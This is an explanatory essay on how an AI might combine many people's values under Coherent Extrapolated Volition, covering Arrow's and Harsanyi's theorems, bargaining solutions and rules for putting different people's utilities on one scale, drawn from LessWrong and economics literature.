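The more practical answer was again utility monsters. Gwern compared the incentive to become one with the incentive to stuff ballot boxes. Qiaochu_Yuan suggested gathering a group of people, brainwashing them into some arbitrary set of values and turning them into utility monsters. Hairyfigment hoped that extrapolating only people who existed before the AI might prevent this, but also saw a subtler trick. Someone could find the person whose desires are easiest to satisfy and choose a measurement that makes that person the monster.

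In his replies, Yudkowsky returned to the question of scale. He imagined sharing the gains from a trade with an AI that wants only paperclips. If it gained a star's worth of paperclips every time he gained one small happy being, he would want to refuse, even if he came out ahead. He suggested setting the scale by the amount of matter the trade affects. AlexMennen answered that adding utilities could lead to the same refusal if the paperclip AI had a tiny weight, or none. Yudkowsky also proposed imagining an auction in which every bidder has the same amount of money, which rules out utility monsters. Bidders might have to pay to block options as well as to get them. Removing a losing option could then rightly change the result, because people would no longer need to spend money on blocking it.

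The anonymous author had suggested that giving up independence might be feasible. He was more reluctant to let the AI have circular preferences, because others could then offer it a series of bets it was sure to lose, which he called an existential risk. Another commenter, jacobt, objected that an imperfect rule needn't be catastrophic. He argued that deciding everything by a worldwide vote in which people score the options wouldn't be ideal, but probably wouldn't end the world. He also noted that Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance, such as picking one voter at random to decide. Muehlhauser's determinism condition excludes those rules, although the lottery proposals of 2010 relied on them.

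### Whether extrapolation could avoid the theorem

Arrow's theorem requires a rule that works for any combination of rankings. With three people and three options there are 2,197 combinations, counting ties, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. CEV's programmers can't know in advance which of these will arise, but extrapolation might leave far fewer possible. If it always brought most people to the same ranking, for example, majority voting would never produce a cycle. Some evidence suggests that deliberation among real people can make their rankings fit together better. Nobody knows whether extrapolation would do the same. Muehlhauser's scenario begins with people who agree on every fact and still want different things.

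One might also argue that CEV has to work only once, on the wishes people turn out to have, whereas independence compares a rule's results for different sets of preferences. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed, the new collective ranking wouldn't need to bear any particular relation to the old one. This is another good reason to give up independence, but the AI would still have to consider many sets of preferences. Its inputs are predictions, often with a lot of spread, and it would need to know how much errors in those predictions affect the outcome.

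CEV also differs from Arrow's rules in that it doesn't have to rank every option. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act where people's wishes cohere and leave other matters open. Allan Gibbard studied rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but treat more options as tied, even when the ties don't fit together into a ranking. He proved that under each of these rules, every member of some group has a veto. Society prefers one option to another if the whole group does, and never if any member prefers the reverse. The fairest version includes everybody in the group, but then one person who wanted humanity turned into paperclips could stop the AI from preferring any other future to that one.

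Partly for that reason, CEV requires broad agreement instead of unanimity, which makes cycles possible again. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options. The first person ranks them in order from 1 to 100, the second starts at 2 and puts option 1 last, the third starts at 3 and puts options 1 and 2 last, and so on. Then 99 people prefer option 1 to option 2, 99 prefer option 2 to option 3, and so on up to option 100, which 99 people prefer to option 1. Even 99% agreement on each of these comparisons doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking, and a superintelligence would have many more than 100 options. Yudkowsky's rule also counts how strongly people feel, which could break the cycle, but only if different people's feelings can be measured in a common unit.

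Some of the worst outcomes don't involve a voting cycle. In Yudkowsky's example, a selfish 80% of people vote on whether to let people torture conscious beings. Because there are only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions.

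## Harsanyi's theorem and the case for a weighted sum

The most upvoted comment on *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* was by Qiaochu_Yuan, who thought a theorem by John Harsanyi was more relevant to CEV than Arrow's. Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine rankings, whereas Harsanyi assumed that each person, and the group as a whole, has preferences about gambles that vNM utilities can represent. In 1955 he proved that if the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever all its members are, it must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities.

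Economists still build on this result. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) call it the foundational result on making collective decisions that are "both rational and democratic". On LessWrong, *Complete Class* (2018) calls it the best justification for utilitarianism.

### Why the theorem holds

Suppose an AI acts for Ana and Ben, and write *U*₁ and *U*₂ for their utilities and *G* for the AI's. The theorem says that there are two fixed numbers *a* and *b* such that, for every option,

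*G* = *a* × *U*₁ + *b* × *U*₂

(One can add a constant, but it makes no difference to any choice.)

The proof is short if we set the status quo at 0 for all three and assume that the AI can give presents. One present is worth 1 to Ana and nothing to Ben, and the other is worth 1 to Ben and nothing to Ana. Let *a* and *b* be the values the AI puts on these two presents. Now take any option X, worth *u* to Ana and *v* to Ben, with both numbers between 0 and 1, and compare two gambles:

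- The first gives X with probability 1/2 and otherwise changes nothing.
- The second gives Ana's present with probability *u*/2, gives Ben's present with probability *v*/2, and otherwise changes nothing.

Ana values both gambles at *u*/2, and Ben values both at *v*/2. Since they are both indifferent, the AI must be too. It values the first gamble at *G*(X)/2 and the second at *au*/2 + *bv*/2, so *G*(X) = *au* + *bv*, which is the formula.

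The other cases need only small changes. If X is worth more than 1 to somebody, we shrink all the probabilities. If X is bad for Ben, his present goes in the first gamble as compensation, instead of in the second. Harsanyi took a slightly different route, as Benchcapon (2018) describes, first showing that multiplying everyone's utility by some number multiplies the group's utility by the same number. His weights still mean the same as *a* and *b* here. Each is the group's utility when one person has 1 and everybody else has 0.

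The theorem doesn't require the weights to be fair, or even positive. An AI that wanted everyone to be as miserable as possible would also be indifferent between two gambles whenever everyone else was. Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, lists the conditions that rule this out. If the AI must rate one gamble at least as highly as another whenever everybody does, no weight can be negative. If it must also prefer the first gamble whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the second, every weight is positive. But Ana's weight could still be a million times Ben's. Johannes Treutlein points out in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum that the theorem doesn't determine how to compare one person's utility with another's. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

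### Mennen's version

By January 2013 Alex Mennen had applied the theorem to CEV in a LessWrong post, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. The obvious way to combine people's preferences, Mennen wrote, is to agree on a scale for each person's utilities and add them up. Many people dislike this because of utility monsters, and Mennen told them that they had "better learn to like it". The argument has three axioms:

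- Every person, and the AI, has preferences that vNM utilities can represent.
- If every person prefers A to B, so does the AI.
- There are some A and B such that every person prefers A to B.

The AI therefore maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities. If it has vNM preferences of any other form, it can choose an option that everyone thinks is worse than the alternative.

Harsanyi's condition was about shared indifference, whereas Mennen's second axiom is about shared preference, but Mennen's axioms together imply Harsanyi's condition. Suppose everyone is indifferent between A and B, but the AI rates B higher by 1. By the third axiom, there are also options C and D such that everyone prefers C to D. Suppose the AI rates C higher than D by 10, and must choose between a 99% chance of A with a 1% chance of C, and a 99% chance of B with a 1% chance of D. Everyone prefers the first gamble.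 The AI violates the second axiom by preferring the second gamble, because it gains 0.99 on average from getting B instead of A and loses only 0.1 from getting D instead of C. The same argument works however weak the AI's preference for B is, as long as the chance of C or D is small enough.

This also explains the harm in an AI having its own tastes in matters that nobody else cares about. The AI would give up a little of what everyone wants in order to satisfy those tastes. Mennen had no objection to an AI that only breaks ties. Economists had studied a version with shared preferences twenty years earlier, in *Harsanyi's social aggregation theorem and the weak Pareto principle* (1993), published in *Social Choice and Welfare*.

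The second axiom is powerful because it covers gambles as well as certain outcomes. One commenter missed this and proposed a counterexample with three people and four outcomes, here labelled K to N:

| | K | L | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Charlie | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Proposed AI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three people share only one preference between outcomes, N over K, and the AI shares it too. But Mennen pointed out that all three would also prefer a coin toss between L and M to K, while the AI is indifferent. The coin toss reveals that the AI gives Charlie a negative weight, since its numbers are Alice's plus Bob's minus Charlie's.

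The commenter then noticed that an AI that copied Charlie's utilities would meet the theorem's requirement, because it would be maximising a weighted sum in which Alice and Bob have zero weight. Mennen agreed that being a weighted sum is "not a strong enough requirement to rule out all bad aggregations". The theorem therefore allows a dictatorship, although it rules out many rules that look fair.

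Harsanyi's theorem excludes rules with a separate term for equality. Suppose an AI adds two people's utilities and subtracts the gap between them. It can give each of them 4 for certain, or toss a coin and give 10 to one and 0 to the other. It scores the certain option at 8 and the coin toss at 0, so it picks the certain option, although both people expect 5 from the coin toss and would choose it. Mennen thought that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already take into account. An egalitarian could reply that the coin toss is certain to leave one of them with nothing, even if both prefer it beforehand. Mongin and Pivato describe this as a lasting conflict between equality before the uncertainty resolves and equality afterwards.

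Another commenter asked why a rule should be rejected just because it could go wrong in some possible choice, since every rule has some bad case and this one might never come up. Mennen answered that if an AI violated the second axiom, people would be tempted to add an exception telling it to do whatever is best for everyone when such an option exists. The exception would surely be an improvement, but the AI would no longer have vNM preferences. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep the first axiom, but some of the critics were happy to give it up.

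### Monsters, and people who change the electorate

Mennen had set out to answer the objection about utility monsters, and proposed either multiplying a monster's utilities by a small weight or choosing a scale on which everybody's utilities fit within the same bounds. This works, but a weight fixes the rate at which the AI trades other people's losses for the monster's gains. If the AI will impose a small loss on other people to give the monster a gain a thousand times as large, it must also ruin them whenever the monster would gain a thousand times what they lose.

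People could also change the total by changing who counts. If the AI adds up the utilities of everyone alive at any given time, someone could get more of what they want by having many children who share their values, or by killing people who don't. The AI would also have an incentive to create people who are easy to please, because that would raise its own score. Mennen therefore edited the post to say that it assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences.

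The next question is which population's values to include in the sum. Mennen first suggested everyone alive when the singularity (the arrival of AI far beyond human ability) occurs. But this rewards having children or killing people before that date, and another commenter imagined the United States launching nuclear weapons at Russia just beforehand. An earlier date would remove the incentive, and Mennen half-seriously proposed the time when the comment raising the problem was posted. Someone else suggested giving less weight to anyone who killed or had children to manipulate the result, but admitted having no workable definition of such manipulation. The same commenter thought that including everyone who has ever lived might be acceptable, since people from the past would probably learn to dislike slavery during the extrapolation.

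The commenter who had imagined the attack on Russia thought the problem was less bad than it sounds, because the same arguments apply to democracy and aren't decisive against it. That is fair, although a democracy holds another election a few years later. Fixing the date solves the incentive problem but, like a permanent division of resources, leaves out people born later.

### Fairness and lotteries

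Suppose six people want the last slice of a pie and can't divide it. Rolling a die seems the fair solution. But an AI with vNM preferences values the die roll at the average of the six possible results, so it can't prefer the roll to every one of them. If the results are equally good, it is indifferent between rolling the die and giving the slice to Ana. If Ana likes pie slightly more than the others do, it prefers to give her the slice for certain. Egalitarian economists had already raised this kind of problem, and Mongin and Pivato credit Peter Diamond with extending their objections to risky choices in 1967.

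The commenter who raised the example concluded that most ways of combining preferences violate Mennen's first axiom, and that there is nothing horrible about this. Mennen replied that one could probably reach the same conclusion without requiring the AI to have vNM preferences. The requirement would instead be that no other rule would be better for everyone on average, whatever choices the AI might face and however likely each is.

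Asked how a rule that maximises the smallest utility would fail this test, Mennen gave an example with two people and three outcomes:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second person | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The AI will have to choose either between A and B or between B and C, with equal probability. If it maximises the smaller utility, it picks B in both cases, because A and C each leave someone with 0. Each person then gets 1. If it maximises the sum, it picks A in the first case and C in the second, because A and C each total 4 and B totals only 2. Each person then has an even chance of 4 or 0, which is worth 2 on average, so both would prefer maximising the sum before they know which choice the AI will face.

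This is a strong argument for some weighted sum, but not for every weighted sum. If the second person's utilities count ten times as much, the AI picks A over B and B over C. The first person then expects 0.5, less than the 1 they would get from the rule that protects whoever is worst off.

The argument also depends on people judging the rule before they know which choice will arise. Once they learn that the choice is between A and B, the first person will want B. Similarly, if six people expect to share many pies, and each is equally likely to be the hungriest each time, they do well if the hungriest always gets the slice. But if Ana is always the hungriest, the other five never get any pie.

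### Two parties who could fight instead

Wei Dai had raised the most serious objection in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, a 2008 message to the SL4 mailing list. He had earlier suggested that two AIs could cooperate by building a third AI whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs and handing over their assets to it. He then found a case in which the two AIs would refuse to do this.

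In the version he gave in response to Mennen, one party gets a utility of 1 if 90% of the universe becomes paperclips and 0 otherwise. The other wants 90% of it to become staples. They can't both succeed. If they fight, each has a 30% chance of winning, and there is a 40% chance that they both lose. A fair coin toss to decide who gets the universe would give each a 50% chance, so both would accept it. Neither would accept a certain win for the other, because that is worth 0 to them and fighting is worth 0.3.

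No AI with vNM preferences can want what these two want. If it gives paperclips a weight of *a* and staples a weight of *b*, and the chance of paperclips is *p*, it maximises

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*)

The maximum is at *p* = 1 when *a* is larger than *b*, and at *p* = 0 when *b* is larger. When they are equal, the AI is indifferent between the coin toss and a certain win for either side. Even then, the smallest practical difference breaks the tie. If the AI is 99% sure it can make the paperclips and 98% sure it can make the staples, it makes paperclips. The staple party can foresee this, so it will fight instead of joining.

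*A fungibility theorem*, another LessWrong post from January 2013, proves that under a convexity condition, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum with no negative weights. The condition holds here if the parties can choose between policies by lottery. The coin toss is Pareto-optimal and maximises the sum with equal weights, but every other value of *p* maximises the same sum, so the weights can't explain why the parties chose 50%.

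A similar point came up when somebody asked whether a moral parliament reduces to a weighted sum. One answer was that a parliament's decision might maximise some weighted sum even if the parliament never calculated one. In the same way, a computation can produce a whole number greater than 1 without multiplying primes, even though every such number is a product of primes.

The standard reply to Wei Dai is to toss the coin before building the AI. Yudkowsky had suggested making the AI's utility function depend on a coin toss. If it lands heads, the parties build an AI that values only paperclips, and if it lands tails, they build one that values only staples. Either AI has valid vNM preferences. The method is general because the parties can agree on any Pareto-optimal division of the chances and then use a coin weighted to match.

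Wei Dai accepted that this works technically but didn't find it satisfying. The two parties have to work out the right lottery themselves, and the AI they build afterwards doesn't represent what they jointly wanted. Whoever loses the toss also has a strong reason to back out, so something must hold them to the agreement, as the supervising system did in the 2010 lottery proposal. The coin toss shows that a machine built after the bargain can maximise a weighted sum, but it leaves open how an AI should combine people's values if the bargain consists of combining them.

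### Altruism or a political bargain

Wei Dai's example starts from the requirement that the AI shouldn't make anyone worse off than they would be without it. Some commenters thought this was plainly unreasonable. Suppose somebody gets much of their happiness from having kidnapped and enslaved another person. Freeing the slave makes the kidnapper worse off, so an AI following the requirement would have to leave the slave in captivity or compensate the kidnapper. Another commenter was content for people with such preferences to lose out, and hoped that few would have them after reflection.

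Wei Dai replied by asking whether CEV is about altruism or about "cooperation/bargaining/politics". If it is only about altruism, programmers could extrapolate just their own wishes, including whatever concern they have for others. If it is a bargain, the programmers have to offer something to anyone who could shut the project down, however unpleasant that person's preferences are.

The difference affects the weights. Suppose the paperclip party has a 50% chance of winning the fight and the staple party has 10%. In Nash's solution, the chance of paperclips, *p*, maximises (*p* − 0.5) × (0.9 − *p*), which gives 70%. Someone who cared equally about both parties would have no reason to favour the one with the better army.

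Yudkowsky had both kinds of reason. In 2004 he thought that programmers didn't deserve a larger vote than anyone else, but he also wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. *SIAI CV critique*, a response to the essay, complained that this amounted to ignoring the politics of AI design. When a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that people's wishes might need to be weighted by geopolitical power if major states became involved, Yudkowsky opposed any unequal weights. His position makes sense as a view about fairness, but as a bargaining position it requires powerful parties to accept equal weights because they are simple and easy to agree on.

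Mennen's post has the same tension. Mennen reasoned like a bargainer about whose utilities to include, calling it an instrumental question about which group to suggest in order to best get what Mennen wanted. Another commenter observed that many of the people with the skills or money to build such an AI believe they deserve more than one seven-billionth of the future. Mennen answered that they could insist on a scale biased in their favour, since no scale is objectively unbiased, but conceded that it would be a problem if everyone did.

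One proposed middle position was that people might accept a risk of losing if nobody could predict who would lose. This resembles Harsanyi's 1953 argument that someone with vNM preferences and an equal chance of being each member of society will judge a policy by the average of everyone's utilities. But real parties know who they are. Wei Dai pointed out that the losers would have to be unpredictable even to someone who knew every detail of the AI's design. Otherwise people would study the design and try to stop the project if they found they would lose.

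Mennen expected that in practice the AI would leave no one worse off, but didn't want to build in a guarantee, because that would make the AI's behaviour depend too much on the status quo. An altruist should worry about this dependence, since the status quo includes the kidnapper's captive. But a bargainer can't avoid it, because people return to the status quo if they refuse a deal.

### Whether the sum measures welfare

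Harsanyi believed he had given utilitarianism a new foundation. Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics but called the result "primarily a representation theorem". A person's vNM utilities represent their choices between gambles, and the theorem does not show that those utilities also measure how well the person's life goes.

Suppose we can measure welfare directly, and Ana and Ben are both cautious, each with a vNM utility equal to the square root of their welfare. Ana would rather have a welfare of 36 for certain, which has a utility of 6, than an even chance of 100 or 0, which has an expected utility of 5. An AI that maximises the sum of their vNM utilities can give Ana 100 and Ben 0, or give them 36 each. The sum is 10 in the first case and 12 in the second, so the AI chooses the second. A classical utilitarian, who maximises total welfare instead, would choose the first, because 100 is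 more than 72.

The economist John Weymark added that even the sum is partly a matter of notation. Ana's and Ben's welfare numbers represent their preferences just as accurately as their utilities do. If we used those numbers as the utilities instead, the AI would make the same choices, but we would say that it adds up the square roots of people's utilities.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer an answer in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks outcomes that involve no risk by total welfare, and assume that this person can extend the ranking to gambles while still meeting Harsanyi's conditions. They prove that the welfare numbers must then also be vNM utilities.

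By Harsanyi's theorem, the utilitarian in the example must rank outcomes by *a* times the square root of Ana's welfare plus *b* times the square root of Ben's. Total welfare is the same whether Ana alone gets 100, Ben alone gets 100 or each gets 50, so the utilitarian must rank all three equally. The first two rank equally only if *a* equals *b*. But the square root of 100 is 10, while two square roots of 50 add up to about 14.1, so 50 each would not rank equally with the other two. So if the assumption holds, Ana and Ben can't both have the preferences described, and their vNM utilities must measure their welfare. Anyone else who meets Harsanyi's conditions then maximises a weighted sum of welfare, though not necessarily with equal weights.

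The proof also needs people's preferences to be varied enough. If everything at stake is a public good, for example, the proof fails if the utilitarian regards any two people as alike. But the assumption about gambles is the easiest one to reject. A utilitarian might maximise expected total welfare and give Ana the gamble on 100 or 0, because its average is 50, even though she would rather have 36 for certain and Ben isn't affected. This breaks the Pareto condition, but a utilitarian who thinks Ana is too cautious may not mind. Fleurbaey and Mongin claim only to have answered Sen's criticism, not to have established utilitarianism.

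Sen's objection is weaker against CEV than against Harsanyi, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to act on people's wishes, which vNM utilities do represent. It is a bigger problem for Mennen's claim that equality has no value beyond what people's aversion to risk already covers. Mennen warned that twice as much vNM utility doesn't mean twice as much goodness. But if vNM utility doesn't measure goodness, we can't infer from Ana's caution about her own gambles how much it matters that Ben has less than she does.

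Jake Nebel explains that the philosopher John Broome suggested another way to connect the two. On Broome's view, when we judge that a benefit to Ana counts for more than a benefit to Ben, we also judge that it is larger. The weights would then express our comparisons between people, but someone would still have to make those comparisons before an AI could use them.

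## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

Harsanyi's theorem leaves programmers free to choose the weights in the sum, and giving Ben a weight of 2 has the same effect as doubling all his utilities. In the town example, they could make any of the three buildings win by changing the weights. A *normalisation* is a rule that removes this freedom by fixing the zero and unit of each person's utility. The choice of zero doesn't affect which option has the highest sum, so most of the debate was about the unit.

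Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, pointed out in 2020 that calling somebody a utility monster isn't meaningful until people's utilities have been normalised to a common scale. A utility monster is a person to whom the chosen scale gives enormous influence. Someone who dislikes the result must either change the scale or defend giving that person so much influence.

Much of the work on putting utilities on one scale came from the Future of Humanity Institute. Around 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord looked for one rule that would work for comparisons both between people and between moral theories. Armstrong wrote in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* (2018) that in a sense they had failed, because none of their rules was better than the others in every way.

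### Range and variance

The simplest rule is *range* scaling, the 0-to-1 scale used for the town:

(*U* − min) / (max − min)

Suppose Ana and Ben have four options, and their utilities already run from 0 to 1:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Option A wins. *Variance* scaling uses the standard deviation σ instead, which measures how far a person's utilities typically lie from their average:

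(*U* − mean) / σ, where σ² is the average of (*U* − mean)²

All of Ana's utilities are 0.5 away from her average, so her σ is 0.5 and her numbers double. Ben's σ is about 0.42, so his numbers grow by a factor of about 2.38. Leaving out the averages, which shift every total equally, A now has 2.24 and B has 2.38, so B wins. (Dividing by the variance σ² itself would be a mistake. If Ana doubled her utilities, her variance would quadruple, and she would end up with half the influence.)

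MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for scaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance. They want a scale to give everyone "equal say", and they think range scaling fails because it depends only on the extremes. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% sure that lying is absolutely wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. Range scaling makes that one lie matter as much on the absolutist view as the difference between ten billion lives of agony and ten billion happy lives matters on the utilitarian one. She would have to tell the truth even if her credence in the absolutist view were 0.000001%. Range scaling similarly favours people who, like Ana, sort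 everything into good and bad with nothing in between.

In one of their two mathematical arguments for scaling utilities by their standard deviation, σ, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord treat each person's utilities as a point in a space with one dimension per option. People who are indifferent between all the options lie on the line where every coordinate is equal, and they have no influence on which option gets the highest sum. A person's distance from that line is therefore a natural measure of their influence, and it is proportional to σ if distance is measured in a straight line. If distance is instead the largest difference along any one dimension, the same argument leads to range scaling. They prefer the straight line because it treats all directions alike, but they grant that it isn't obviously correct.

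The second argument comes from the study of voting power. Suppose an AI gives someone slightly more weight, and we know nothing about what everyone else wants. The chance that this changes the AI's choice between two options is proportional to the gap between that person's utilities for them. If the choice changes, the person gains that gap, so their expected gain is proportional to the gap squared. Averaged over all pairs of options, the squared gap is twice the variance of the person's utilities. So if everyone's utilities have the same variance, everyone has the same expected gain from a little extra weight. I find this argument better than the first in one respect, because it gives a reason for using squares.

 

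Variance scaling has a weakness: its result depends on how the options are listed. If we add a copy of B that differs only in the ink it is printed in, range scaling still picks A by 1.1 to 1. But Ana's σ is now about 0.49 and Ben's about 0.47, which gives A 2.25 and B 2.11, so listing B twice makes it lose its lead. Armstrong considered this kind of sensitivity a big worry, since the world is full of details that nobody cares about. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord would weight options by how likely one was to face them before seeing any evidence. Two copies could then share the weight of one option, but somebody has to supply those probabilities.

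Any rule for putting utilities on one scale also has to specify which options to scale over. If the AI uses only the options at hand and there are two of them, the utility gap between them becomes the same size for everyone, so adding up the utilities amounts to a majority vote, which brings back Condorcet's cycles. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore scale over all the decisions one might face, which also allows a decision to matter more to one person than to another. They accept that this is much harder, because one rarely knows where an option falls among all possible ones.

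### Bargaining without a common unit

Nash's solution doesn't need a common unit of utility, because it maximizes the product of people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what they get if they fail to agree. Suppose the disagreement point for Ana and Ben is D, and they can agree on a lottery between A and B. The product is largest if they choose A with probability 5/9 and B otherwise, which is worth about 0.56 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben.

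Nash's solution can leave someone worse off when the available options improve. Suppose two people each get 0 without a deal, and can agree on 0.75 each, or on 1 for either of them and 0 for the other. Nash's solution is 0.75 each. Now suppose a new option gives the first person 1 and the second 0.7. The product of their utilities is 0.7, compared with 0.5625 before, so Nash's solution switches to the new option. The second person loses 0.05, even though for any amount the first person gets, the second could now get at least as much as before.

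The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* solution prevents this by giving up Nash's assumption about options that become unavailable. Write *m* for the most that each person could get if the other did whatever they wanted. The two people then choose the best outcome at which each gets the same fraction of their largest possible gain:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂)

In the last example, both people get 0.75 before the new option appears and about 0.77 afterwards. Ana and Ben would take A with about 53% probability, which is worth 0.53 to each.

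The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can also give odd results. Demski imagined two people, each with a dollar on their path. The second person will later pass the first person's dollar too, and can take it if it is still there. The first can therefore get at most $1 and the second at most $2, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them $0.67 and $1.33, while Nash's gives them $1 each. A commenter answered that Demski had chosen the wrong disagreement point. Each person can pick up their own dollar, and if bargaining starts from there, both solutions leave them with $1 each.

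That reply is right about the example, but it shows how much the result depends on the disagreement point. In another of Demski's cases, two people are splitting a dollar, and one can destroy $20 of the other's money at no cost to themselves. If the disagreement point includes this threat, Nash's solution gives the whole dollar to the person making it, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's leaves the victim about 5 cents.

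### The slug and the galaxy

Armstrong had the opposite worry, that a scale could fail to reflect power. In *Gains from trade* (2013), he imagined a meeting between a New Republic that spans the galaxy and a slug that possibly owns one leaf. If they maximised the sum of their range-scaled utilities, a sizeable part of the galaxy's production would go to the slug, which the Republic would not accept. Armstrong also doubted that it made sense to weight the two equally, since the Republic's utility already combines the preferences of countless individuals.

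His *mutual worth* solution starts from a default point, such as both sides going home with what they have. Each side's unit is what it would gain from controlling all of the other's decisions, and the two sides maximise the sum:

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) / (*m*₁ − *d*₁) + (*u*₂ − *d*₂) / (*m*₂ − *d*₂)

One unit of utility for each side is what it could gain by controlling the other, which is a leaf for the Republic and a galaxy for the slug. Suppose the Republic has a million leaves and the slug has one, and both value leaves in proportion to their number. A leaf then counts a million times as much when the Republic has it, so the solution takes away the slug's only leaf.

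Having few resources puts the slug at a disadvantage here, because the more it would gain from the other side's resources, the less each gain counts. An AI that weighed people's values this way would give the least weight to those with the least to offer, though the method may describe what a strong party would agree to.

Armstrong accepted that one side could lose from a deal. He argued that if you don't know whom you will meet, or which side will be stronger, you do better on average by maximising the sum of utilities than by insisting on equal fractions or on never losing. This argument doesn't apply to someone who already knows their position. In the comments, Armstrong agreed that people who know more about what they face could choose the solution that suits them.

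Wei Dai found that a tiny difference in wealth can decide who gets all the resources. Say Alice has 1.01 units of some resource and Carol has 0.99, and both value it in proportion to the amount. Alice could gain 0.99 from controlling Carol, and Carol could gain 1.01 from controlling Alice, so each unit counts slightly more when it goes to Alice, and she gets all of it. Another commenter added that Alice should then turn down a gift to both of them if it would make Carol richer than her. Armstrong replied that any rule that maximises a sum behaves this way when people's gains trade off at a constant rate, but that in reality they seldom do for long.

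### What people would pay to decide

Most of these units have something in common, as Armstrong noted in *Normalising utility as willingness to pay* (2019). Each is the most utility that a person would give up to make all the decisions themselves, instead of accepting some alternative:

| Rule | Alternative to deciding everything yourself |
|---|---|
| Range | Someone with exactly the opposite wishes decides |
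| Max-mean | Chance decides |
| Mutual worth | Both sides stay at the default point |

Variance scaling and Nash's solution don't fit this pattern, because they depend on squares or products of utilities.

The comparison makes it easier to see what is arbitrary about each scale. For instance, it is unclear why Ana's influence should depend on how badly her worst enemy could treat her. Armstrong had long preferred the max-mean unit, the gap between a person's best option and their average one. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* describes this gap as what someone who didn't know their own utility would give up to learn it. But MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objected that the unit favours people who dread a few terrible options over people who hope for a few wonderful ones. The unit also depends on how one lists the options, and its average includes options that nobody would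 pick.

In *Best utility normalisation method to date* (2019), Armstrong therefore replaced the random choice of an option with a randomly chosen dictator. One unit of a person's utility is then what they would gain by deciding everything themselves instead of letting a randomly chosen person decide. Adding copies of an option, or options that nobody would choose, no longer changes the scale.

This rule counts majorities twice. Suppose nine people want one thing and a tenth person wants another, and everyone rates their own choice at 1 and the other at 0. A random dictator gives each of the nine an expected 0.9, so their unit is 0.1 and their utilities are multiplied by 10. The tenth person expects 0.1, so their unit is 0.9 and their utilities are multiplied by only 1.11. Together, the nine outweigh the tenth by 81 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Armstrong saw the problem but found no fix he was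 happy with.

Armstrong (2017), in *A permutation argument for comparing utility functions*, tried to derive a common scale from symmetry. Cotton-Barratt suspected him of "getting something for nothing". He guessed that the hidden assumption lay in how Armstrong had paired up the two sides of the comparison, since a different pairing would have worked equally well.

### Money and matter as a measure

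A commenter on Armstrong's 2018 post suggested scaling utilities so that a dollar is worth the same under every moral theory. In case dollars have no value under some theory, the scale could instead use a small share of everything you own. This would avoid basing today's decisions on remote best and worst cases. But the commenter later found a mistake. Suppose each additional dollar spent on a theory is worth less under that theory. Spending less on it makes its next dollar more valuable, so keeping a dollar's value equal across theories means reducing that theory's weight. You then spend even less on it, and this continues until it gets nothing.

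In the discussion of *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV*, Yudkowsky suggested scaling by the amount of matter a trade affects, which also uses a resource as the measure. In his example of the paperclip-making AI, a star's worth of paperclips, instead of a single small one, would then have to be set against a star's worth of happy beings. He thought this measure might emerge by itself if many superintelligences bid against each other in an auction, because they would buy matter wherever it was cheapest. He didn't work this out in detail. If the unit were what someone would gain from a little more matter, the scale would have the same problem as the dollar, and people with very little would lose influence because they needed more.

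### From 2020 onwards

Demski reviewed the main rules in 2020 and found none clearly best. Normalisation treats people's scales even-handedly, but if two people are splitting a dollar and value it equally, their total utility is the same whether they get half each or one of them gets it all. Bargaining solutions pick the even split, but they can reward threats. They would also give animals little, because animals can do us less harm than we can do them. Demski asked whether any approach had the advantages of both, and left the question open.

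Demski also asked how to count people who care about each other. Suppose there are five siblings, and each one's utility is the strength of their own wants plus a tenth of every other sibling's utility, except that Primus adds a fifth. If an AI adds up the five utilities, Primus's own wants get a weight of about 1.77, and those of each other sibling get about 1.94. The most generous sibling therefore has the least influence. Demski didn't think a rule should punish altruism. A commenter saw nothing wrong with the result, because helping the others already gives Primus some of what Primus wants.

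In 2022 Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, proposed a way to avoid choosing a unit. He compared a utilitarian, who maximises the average utility, with an egalitarian, who maximises the utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a unit, and both can have monsters. The egalitarian's monster is someone who hates everything and whose utility can never rise much above zero, so an egalitarian AI would devote nearly all its resources to that person. Garrabrant had no direct way to find the right unit, but he showed that if we know everyone's zero and how much weight each person deserves, there is always a choice of units under which the utilitarian and the egalitarian can agree on an option, which is Nash's solution.

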